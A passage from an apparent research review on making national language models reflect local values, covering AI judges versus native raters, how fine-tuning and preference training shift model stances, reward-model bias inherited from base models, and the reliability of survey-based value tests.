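The 7B judge gained 16 points on CARB and overtook Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 in these three languages. But nearly half of the training data came from the same process as the test, so a judge could have learned what CARB's wrong answers tend to look like. The gains on M-RewardBench were only 3 to 4 points. RM-R1 improved by 21 points after retraining and finished only 3 points behind the 7B Think-as-Locals judge, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the data and a little from the new reward design.

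The repeated alteration tests provide better evidence. In these tests, Think-as-Locals made the judge more sensitive to changed concepts and less sensitive to surface changes. The tests again concern customs. The published experiments assess Think-as-Locals as a judge and don't use its scores to train a language model.

The team's own case study also raises doubts about the method's name. The question is whether Chinese guests usually arrive on time or slightly late. The trained judge correctly favors punctuality, weighting accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%. Those criteria would suit almost any factual question in any country. The correct answer came from knowledge of the custom, and nothing in the judge's reasoning was distinctively Chinese.

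### AI judges against native raters

Studies published since late 2025 that compare AI judges with people suggest that a judge does well when it has a written standard to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges and three human annotators saw the same documented norm and decided whether an answer was aligned with it. Each judge agreed with the annotators about 86% of the time, and when a judge called an answer aligned, the annotators agreed 96% of the time. CultureRL used a similar method, and these results support using AI to apply a norm that local people have already chosen.

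Judges also seem able to identify which values a text expresses. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), models scored statements on Hofstede's dimensions from −2 to +2. Their combined scores differed from the combined human scores by 0.33 to 0.59 points, while individual annotators differed from each other by 0.50 to 1.20. Combining scores cancels out some individual disagreement, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the models were better than a typical annotator. Recognizing that a statement is individualist is also easier than deciding whether it suits a user in Amman. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how well models judge the values implied in a text and found large gaps between languages and between issues.

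Judges do much worse when they have to find the errors themselves. *JuICE* (2026) had 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written answers. Some errors were factual, but others depended on what something suggests to local readers. For example, one story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. The six best judges caught 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture but only 19% to 31% of cases where an answer left out essential cultural context.

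Giving one of the judges definitions and examples of each kind of error increased its F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44. It found more errors but also raised more false alarms. The judges' tendency to miss omissions is worrying for a national project, because a secular answer to a believer may be at fault for never mentioning God even if it contains nothing false.

Judges can also mistake surface features for quality when they grade cultural reasoning. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and trained annotators. In about a quarter of the 78 cases where they disagreed strongly, the judge confused length with logical consistency.

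Agreement between AI judges and human raters varies widely across communities and measures. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had AI judges and community representatives rate illustrated stories for five African communities. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo, but no judge performed consistently across all five communities. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with one human annotator on four measures. Agreement was 0.83 on one measure and about 0.1, barely above chance, on two others, where Gemini's average scores were roughly ten times the annotator's.

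Adding more judges may not help much. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. A panel of five general models like Fanar's cannot correct a mistake by voting if most of its members make it.

### Which humans should the judge agree with?

On contested questions, a single score for agreement with humans can hide disagreement between countries. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries whether AI replies showed problems such as political bias, stereotyping or support for a user's delusions. Majorities in different countries gave opposite labels on 4 of the 11 underlying questions, and all 12 countries agreed on only one. The best AI judge scored 0.63 for agreement with the annotators, where 1 is perfect. The judges agreed most with annotators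 in countries where the annotators also agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria. These comparisons are rough because each country had only five annotators.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a figure combining two groups can be misleading. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated images of food, clothing and buildings, many chosen because the groups were likely to disagree about them. Annotators mostly agreed within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12.

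Six AI judges, including the three from American companies, were closer overall to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones. This seems to be mainly because the judges rarely gave low ratings, and the Chinese annotators were usually more generous on the disputed images. A judge can therefore appear to share a group's values because it is lenient on the same items. Telling the judges to answer as Americans only partly corrected the bias, and showing them sample ratings increased it. The judges rated images, so the effect may differ in size for text.

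Training on local judgments is the more direct remedy. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on preferences from people in seven countries and improved results for minority groups by up to 7 points over its baseline.

A general model used in place of local annotators is safest when it checks answers against facts or norms that local people have written down. When the model has to choose the standard itself, as GPT-4 largely did for AceGPT, a high overall agreement rate is weak reassurance, because easy factual comparisons can dominate it. A project could test the model cheaply by adapting CARB's concept test to contested questions. Local people would write pairs of answers that take opposite sides on topics such as divorce or care for parents but match in length, style and accuracy, then record how many of them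 prefer each side. If the model's choices don't follow theirs, more AI labels will only repeat the error.

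## How much of the foreign model's values survives?

The national model starts from the foreign base model's weights, and in many projects the reward model that scores answers during training does too. Even if the local judgments are perfect, training on them has to overcome the preferences already in those weights.

### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' opinions throughout SFT and preference training. They trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions from PRISM five times. The questions covered 11 topics, including immigration, religion, family and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they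 agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

One study compared two popular SFT datasets, neither meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by another OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the share of answers favoring immigration by 15 points. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's supported immigration.

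In many of WildChat's neutral examples, the model avoids the question. In a sample of 500, 62% resembled refusals and only 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A national project that trains on this data may produce a model that avoids questions about religion because GPT-3.5 avoided them. Similarly, GPT-4 wrote the answers to AceGPT's Arabic questions, and those answers may have influenced AceGPT's stances more than GPT-4's later preference labels did.

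Training examples that contain no opinions can also pass on a model's leanings. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, researchers trained Llama models to side with one of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats or Republicans, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, on common sense, exam subjects and school mathematics. Smaller models trained on the answers picked up some of their teacher's leaning in every combination tested, even when they came from a different model family. The teacher models had unusually strong leanings, so the effect of an ordinary model's answers may be smaller. But a project that reuses millions of machine-written English examples can't assume that even the mathematics examples are neutral.

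### Why ordinary preference pairs change little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which minimizes

−log sigmoid(β × [average log P(preferred) − average log P(rejected)] − γ).

The averages are per word piece, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Like ORPO, which the Polish project used, SimPO uses no reference model.

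They conclude that ordinary preference training changes values little or not at all, but their own figures are more mixed. With UltraFeedback, DPO raised support for abortion, immigration and climate action by 7 points or less, while making answers on all three less neutral by 10 to 13 points. PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO by 27. These shifts are not negligible, though they are smaller than the 38 points from SFT.

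Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a small value gap between the answers in each preference pair. They estimated the stance of both answers and found that in most pairs the two barely differed. The preferred answer was usually longer, better written or different in tone. Training on such pairs does not directly push the model to change its stance.

The stance can still shift indirectly. Suppose a model gives secular answers 90% of the time and religious ones 10%. Half of the secular answers are long, but only a fifth of the religious ones are. Annotators compare only secular answers and prefer the long ones, and training multiplies the odds of any long answer against a short one by 9. The relative weights of long secular, short secular, long religious and short religious answers go from 45, 45, 2 and 8 to 405, 45, 18 and 8. The religious share falls from 10% to about 5.5%, although no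 annotator judged a religious answer. A similar effect could explain why ordinary pairs moved some opinions in these experiments, though Bhatia and colleagues didn't test it.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs in which the two answers expressed widely different values. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In some runs they marked the supporting answer as preferred, and in others the opposing one.

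The table shows by how many percentage points the share of answers on the preferred side changed, averaged here over the 11 topics. It leaves out Qwen with Alpaca because the published changes for that model are identical to Llama's, which is probably a copying error.

| Model and SFT data | Preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
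| Llama 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

With DPO, fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposing answers could greatly change a model's opinions. On abortion, the Llama model trained on WildChat moved 84 points toward support or 90 points toward opposition, depending only on which answer the researchers had marked as preferred. This fits the Polish project's success with safety, where the two answers in a pair, a refusal and harmful instructions, also differ sharply.

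Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO strengthens stances a model already has but only partly reverses stances that conflict with the preference data. The Llama model trained on Alpaca started out supportive of climate action. When the preference data favored opposition, support fell by 25 points but opposition rose by only 11, with the difference going to neutral answers. The Llama model trained on WildChat doesn't show this asymmetry, perhaps because it was mostly neutral and had little to reverse.

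The base model also affected the results for the two models trained on WildChat. Both had the same SFT data and preference pairs, and DPO moved them about equally toward support. But it moved Llama 49 points toward opposition and Qwen only 23. On religion, the shifts were 38 points for Llama and 17 for Qwen. Qwen seems to have remained more resistant to the opposing answers even after SFT, but with only one model from each family, we can't tell whether its pretraining was the cause.

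PPO barely changed the models trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and they found that a smaller penalty allowed more change. But their β was only 0.05, so by the formula given earlier, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by e^20, or about 485 million, if training ran to completion. The penalty may slow training, but it can't keep the end point so close to the start. PPO also moved the Llama model trained on Alpaca 36 points toward opposition, more than DPO did.

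One difference between the two cases is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. After SFT on WildChat, the models mostly wrote neutral answers. The reward model had been trained on pairs in which both answers took a side, so it had little basis for scoring a committed answer above a neutral one. The Alpaca model took sides more often, so PPO had more committed answers to learn from. If this is right, a national project that starts from an evasive model will gain little from a local reward model until SFT has taught the model to take a side.

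The ranking of the algorithms is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They reasonably took each method's settings from earlier work, but part of DPO's larger effect may come from its higher learning rate.

The results on family values are easy to misread. In the opposing runs, the preferred answers defended traditional family structures. DPO then raised Llama's "oppose" share by 20 points and its "support" share by 18. For Qwen, "support" rose by 21 points and "oppose" by only 5. This is probably because the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each answer supported "family and relationship values", and an answer praising traditional marriage can reasonably count as doing so. The rise in "support" therefore probably doesn't mean that Qwen became less traditional.

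### Undoing a stance the model already has

A national project usually aims to replace a foreign model's existing leaning, so it needs a method that can remove it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the researchers used SFT to make 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers to US survey questions ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures of the two parties' answers.

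A second round of SFT brought every copy to an even balance when the new data were roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan copy back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. Some training sequences that included GRPO failed to do this with any mixture of answers.

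This is what the formula for preference training predicts, because evenly split labels leave the model's original odds unchanged. To turn a lean into an even split, the share of labels favoring the other answer has to be

sigmoid(β × ln(initial odds)).

Suppose a foreign model gives its preferred answer 99% of the time. For DPO to bring it to an even split, about 61% of local preferences must favor the other answer at β = 0.1, and 91% at β = 0.5. With SFT, only 50% of the example answers would need to favor it. So if a country is evenly divided on divorce and the model nearly always takes one side, DPO on a representative sample of local preferences will not correct it, but SFT on equal numbers of example answers from each side could.

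Values from later training also seem easier to remove when they contradict earlier ones. The researchers fine-tuned their models again on the opposing party's answers. Among models with three earlier stages of training, those whose later stages had reversed their first leaning switched sides on 83% of questions if they had become Democratic and 62% if they had become Republican. Those that had kept their first leaning throughout switched on 28% and 25%, respectively. A ministry or company that fine-tunes a national model for its own purposes could therefore bring back some of the values the national project had removed.

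On questions that the training data did not cover, the models' answers shifted in the same direction as on covered questions, but by less. Foreign values are therefore most likely to survive on topics missing from the training data. All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions and American groups, and opinions about family or religion in another country may be harder or easier to change.

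### The base model inside the reward model

Foreign values can also survive through the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each model score hundreds of single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ranking the words by score shows what a reward model favors without depending on a few hand-picked answers.

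The researchers used psychologists' dictionaries to group the words into categories, including agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 27 wordings of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 wordings that asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

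These differences are relative, because even the Llama models had more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also tested categories closer to the traditional values that many national projects care about. When asked for the greatest thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when asked for the worst thing. A reward model that gives "loyalty" a high score for both questions may just favor the word. The evidence for inherited values is much stronger for agency, communion and care.

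The researchers found the same split between agency and communion in the word probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, both before and after their developers' chat training. They then compared Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion weights with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more toward "freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "love", and the gap generally grew with size. The reward models evidently inherited this difference.

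A small bias toward foreign answers in the reward model can have a large effect on later training. In the earlier example, a foreign model gives local answer B 10% of the time and 75% of annotators prefer it. At β = 0.5, training with an accurate reward model raises B to 50%. If the reward model's foreign weights lower B's score by 0.5 relative to A's, the reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.60 and B reaches only 27%. If the annotators are evenly split, the same bias reduces B to about 4%, so training moves the model further toward the foreign answer. Reward-model training should correct such an error on questions with plenty of local labels, but the danger is greater on questions with few or none.

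DPO avoids this problem. Its built-in reward depends on how far the new model has moved from the reference model, so the reward starts at zero for every answer. The foreign model still influences the result through the reference model, but the project doesn't add a second set of foreign leanings.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found that the base model has a lasting effect. They tested how models balance honesty and kindness, for example when a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with DPO or PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, and the base model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. However, all their PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model,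 so changing the dataset couldn't change how that model scored an answer.

In the American survey experiments, by contrast, the sequence of training methods had more effect than the choice of base model on how strongly a model exaggerated the majority view. The data may explain this difference. The survey examples stated opinions outright, whereas UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly don't, so the base model's existing leanings have more influence.

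### How many local pairs are enough?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and concluded that reducing the gap takes roughly 100,000 or more. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained even with 106,000 pairs.

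Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

Most national datasets are much smaller than this.

| Data | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run by Christian and colleagues | 106,000 | General English preferences |
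| PLLuM | 57,374 | Mostly general tasks in Polish |
| AceGPT's reward model | About 24,000 | Half Arabic, labeled by GPT-4; half general English |
| Opposing pairs by Bhatia and colleagues | 9,453 | Opposite stances on 11 topics |
| CARE | At most 3,490 | Questions about three cultures |

The data threshold found by Christian and colleagues allows only a rough comparison with these projects. By that measure, AceGPT's reward model had less than a quarter of the data needed, and CARE would have had a few percent. But the PLLuM and CARE teams trained their language models directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Christian and colleagues used English data, small models and one-word answers, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a national value. Their threshold is also approximate, because they tested only a few amounts of data and appear to have trained one model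 at each.

The content of the pairs may also matter more than their number. With DPO, 61,000 ordinary pairs raised support on three topics by at most 7 points, while 9,453 opposing pairs moved opinions by dozens of points. If one in fifty of AceGPT's pairs set a religious answer against a secular one, only about 480 pairs would have trained the reward model directly on that choice. Nobody has counted the actual number. A few thousand pairs on contested questions could plausibly shift opinions more than 100,000 pairs on recipes and job applications, but no published experiment has tested whether they would also close the gap between reward models built on different base models.

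Training methods can also reduce the amount of data needed. Oh and colleagues report that their method for fitting reward models to people in seven countries was up to 280% more data-efficient than ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset.

### What a local project can do

No study appears to have repeated either main experiment with preferences from native annotators. The closest study is a Sri Lankan project that used only SFT. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people and kept 40 values that a majority endorsed. They used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news into about 150,000 short English examples, each linking a situation to one of these values, and translated them into Sinhala with Google Translate. They then trained three foreign base models on these examples and 50,000 general Sinhala ones.

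In the test, a model had to decide which of two statements was justifiable, or whether both or neither were. The training improved the Qwen models in both English and Sinhala and reduced their invalid answers. It did not improve Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, as consistently. This difference may have little to do with values, because Aya's developers do not list Sinhala among its main languages, and the training examples called for explanations while the test required a choice. Still, CARE's uneven gains across four base models also suggest that a method that works on one foreign model may not work as well on another.

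Training can also change a model's answers without making them more local. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained a small multilingual model on as few as 2,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or news articles, then gave it 237 statements based on the World Values Survey to complete. Between 7% and 43% of its choices changed, depending on the text and language. The religious texts caused only slightly more change than the neutral ones, and the amount of text mattered more than its source. A project should therefore train a second copy on the same amount of neutral local text to see how many answers change anyway.

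The evidence supports putting local values into SFT first. Local people can write answers to contested questions, and the project can set the mix of answers to match a survey. The trained model may still exaggerate the majority view. In the American survey experiments, SFT alone exaggerated it on the questions covered in training, and did so more than training sequences that ended in GRPO. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration. The project should also check the stances in any general SFT data it borrows, because that data may contain hundreds of thousands of refusals or secular replies, compared with a few thousand local answers.

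For contested questions, preference training can use pairs of answers that differ only in their values, as suggested earlier for testing AI judges. With Bhatia and colleagues' method of labeling the stance of both answers, a project could find and replace pairs that don't differ in values before it pays annotators. Some pairs should include one neutral answer and one that takes a side. Otherwise the reward model won't learn whether local people want the language model to take sides.

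If the project uses a reward model, it can train several versions, each from a different foreign base model but on the same local preference pairs, and use them all to score new answers to contested questions. Where the scores disagree, the local data have not overridden the foreign weights, and more native judgments would help most on those questions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the local data have overridden them, because models from different companies may share a leaning. Native annotators should therefore also check a sample of the answers on which all the reward models agree.

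## Do the tests show that a model's values changed?

Suppose a Jordanian team has trained a foreign model on local judgments and wants to know whether this changed what the model tells a woman who is thinking of leaving her husband. The team could quiz the model on divorce law, ask it a survey question, have another model grade its advice, ask Jordanians to compare its advice from before and after training, or study real conversations. The model could improve on any one of these tests without improving on the others.

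### Five checks on one question

A quiz on cultural facts might include a question about which courts hear divorce cases in Jordan. A higher score shows that the model can recall more facts about the country but, as with ACVA, doesn't show what advice the model would give.

Survey questions with fixed options, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, are about values, and the team can compare the model's answers with those of a national sample. But the result shows only which number the model picks when asked for one. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey matching as a way to assess cultural alignment. That goes too far, because none of the other checks shows how opinion is divided across a whole population.

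If the team asks the model to give advice in its own words, the answer is closer to what the woman would read. A second model can then grade the advice or label its stance. To the extent that the second model is reliable, this can show that the advice changed, but not that Jordanians would approve of the change.

To learn which version's advice Jordanians prefer, the team has to let them compare the two versions' advice without knowing which is which. Even then, they may prefer one version's advice for its better Arabic rather than its values.

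Ordinary use is the hardest to study. The woman may never ask about divorce directly, but instead describe a quarrel, mention her children and object to the first reply. Testing whether the trained model's stance lasts through such an exchange requires records of real conversations, which users would have to agree to share. None of the projects below appears to have published such a test.

| Project | Main checks | Conclusion they allow |
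|---|---|---|
| AceGPT | Quiz; general answers rated by GPT-4 and three Arabic speakers; outside survey test | The whole training process moved survey answers toward Egyptians'; the reward model's effect on values is unknown |
| CARE | Open answers about culture, graded by GPT-4o | Answers about customs improved; contested values remain untested |
| PLLuM | Harmful requests, general tasks, answer quality, essays | Preference training made answers safer; closeness to Polish opinion is unknown |
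| Krutrim | General answers, compared by a language model | Answer quality may have changed; values remain untested |
| Fanar 2.0 | Quiz; scored test of cultural alignment | The whole process changed how the model answers; the preference pairs' share is unknown |
| Sencar and colleagues | Blind comparison by three scholars | Answers moved toward those scholars' framework |
| CultureLLM | Mostly detection of offensive content | Classification improved; any change in values is an inference |
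| CultureRL | WVS, Hofstede's questionnaire, offensive content, open answers compared by GPT-4o | Survey answers changed, partly on questions used in training; local approval is unknown |
| *Value Drifts* | Stance of open answers, labeled by GPT-4o | Preference pairs can change the stances a model expresses; no country's approval was at issue |

### Reversing the list of options

Most claims that a model's values are close to a country's are based on its answers to survey questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such answers depend on the way the questions are presented in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied only the order of the options, from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and whether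 the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text.

The countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the list could shift them by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues also tested the models less directly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to express opposite ends of each of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated 600 pairs. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, how many points the scale had, whether the models gave reasons, and whether the prompt called them a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Each of these changes had a statistically significant effect on at least three dimensions, but not on all six.

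They also grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions. These groups matched the ones based on all six hardly better than chance, both in human data and in the models' answers. So if training has brought a model closer to Jordanians on religion, the team can't assume it has done the same on work or politics.

Finally, they told the models to answer as a typical person from each country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because the national figures appear to be averages while a model picks one option per question. For example, two countries with averages of 0.50 and 0.55 are 0.05 apart, but a model that picks either end of the scale is about 0.5 from both, as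 are many of their citizens.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to hold a value. Earlier research found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues saw a similar ranking of 11 countries when the scale had no neutral option, but when they added "no preference," the model chose it every time. That choice doesn't prove that the model has no leaning, since one could still show up in its advice, so a national project should run both versions. There is also no agreed way to correct for the format. *GYROval* (2026) lists studies that disagree about whether removing fixed options makes a model's cultural leanings look stronger or weaker.

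These problems are worst for claims such as "this model is closest to Jordan." A before-and-after comparison in a single format is safer because a constant bias cancels out, but training can change the bias. Suppose that a model picks the first option 40% of the time regardless of its content, and otherwise agrees and disagrees equally often. With "agree" listed first, it agrees 70% of the time. If training only removes this habit, agreement falls to 50%, and the model seems to have moved 20 points toward public opinion in a country that is evenly split. With "disagree" listed first, the same training raises agreement from 30% to 50%. The average over both orders is 50% before and after training, which correctly shows no change of opinion.

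### How precisely a survey can place a model

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate the sources of this instability. They put the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map to 12 models, with 30 wordings of the instructions and ten repeated runs. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models.

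The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case, so this count may be too high. The signal is the difference between models rather than between countries, so if all the models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even for a fairly precise measurement.

Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by up to 2.4 units on the map, about GPT-4o's average distance from the surveyed countries in the study by Tao and colleagues. A small Qwen model moved by 0.11. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map. The tests therefore seem reliable for showing a broad Western lean, but not for a model's exact position. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT-7B, one of two models left off the map, because it declined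 to answer about national pride.

The results also depend on how researchers draw answers from a model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four models. When a Mistral model wrote an explanation before answering and sampled its answers at random, its mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.022. When it wrote an explanation but always took the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

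Libovický also checked whether the models' answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral setup whose answers came closest to national averages reproduced such patterns poorly. Its distance from the American pattern was 1.62, while human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Matching a country's averages therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned how opinions correlate there.

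Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance, but they don't conclude that survey tests are worthless. A national project could make that commitment by publishing its questions, formats and scoring before it trains anything.

### Do survey answers predict what a model writes?

Even a stable survey score would matter little if it were unrelated to the advice people receive. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. It used 104 real queries, each with five prepared replies. Earlier research had linked these replies to personal values by asking people which ones matched their own thinking. Song, Choi and colleagues then measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply and used these probabilities to rank ten values.

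On average, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the models' answers to a standard values questionnaire, while two versions of the questionnaire agreed with each other at 0.74. The correlation ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen model to 0.72 for another. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain background changed its questionnaire answers in realistic ways but did not change its likely replies to match. A model that answers a survey convincingly as a Jordanian might therefore still give Jordanian users the same advice as before.

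Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items reveal which value they measure, so a model can answer them consistently. When they disguised the items, the answers became less consistent. Their method is also limited because the models never wrote open-ended replies.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found a similarly weak link between questionnaire scores and choices of action. The study turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. Across ten American and Chinese models, the choices had an average correlation of 0.32 with questionnaire scores. The correlation for 47 Americans was 0.41, so the weak link is not peculiar to models. Rewording the prompt changed the models' choices much less than their questionnaire answers, which suggests that some formats avoid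 part of the instability described above.

All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99. That might mean their values in practice are nearly the same, whatever their country of origin. But their choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average human choices, and two language models had written all the actions. Perhaps some values led to more sensible-sounding actions, and nearly all the models and people picked those.

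Other results are more favorable to surveys. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's stated values with its choice of actions for 12 countries and found mostly small differences, with larger ones for values such as independence. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that direct WVS answers significantly predicted choices in matching scenarios for most of the values tested. But a statistically significant link can still be weak, and choosing between written options is a different task from writing advice.

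None of these studies trained a model to match a survey and then examined its writing. Jo (2026) did both in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Training on Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions reduced the model's average distance from human opinion on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo then gave the original and trained models eight ordinary prompts, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, sampled 100 replies to each, and found no discernible difference. However, Jo read the replies for general trends instead of counting stances, and the training had adjusted only the probabilities of answer letters. CultureRL is less open to this problem because it rewarded written responses. Still, Jo's result shows that a model's survey answers can improve while its ordinary writing appears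 unchanged.

### What naming the country achieves without training

If one sentence in the prompt moves the original model as far toward Jordanian opinion as a year of annotation does, the annotation has achieved less than the before-and-after scores suggest. The Jordanian team should therefore test both the original and the trained model, with and without the country's name in the prompt. If the trained model is closer to Jordanian opinion than the original only when the prompt names Jordan, it has learned to answer as a Jordanian when prompted. Its default answers have changed if they are also closer when the prompt doesn't mention the country.

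*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a July 2026 study, shows how much prompting alone can change a model's answers. The researchers put 101 WVS-derived questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the gap between each answer and the national distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, then compared it with the gap when the model was asked in English with no country specified. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, with negative numbers where the gap grew.

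| Model | Gap in English, no country | Local language only | User is from the country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

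Even the prediction prompt closed only 6% to 21% of the gap. Part of the gap could not close, because the researchers took one answer per question. If 60% of a country agrees and 40% disagrees, the best single answer is still 0.4 away from that split. Gemini also gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions under the prediction prompt, so its results leave out the rest.

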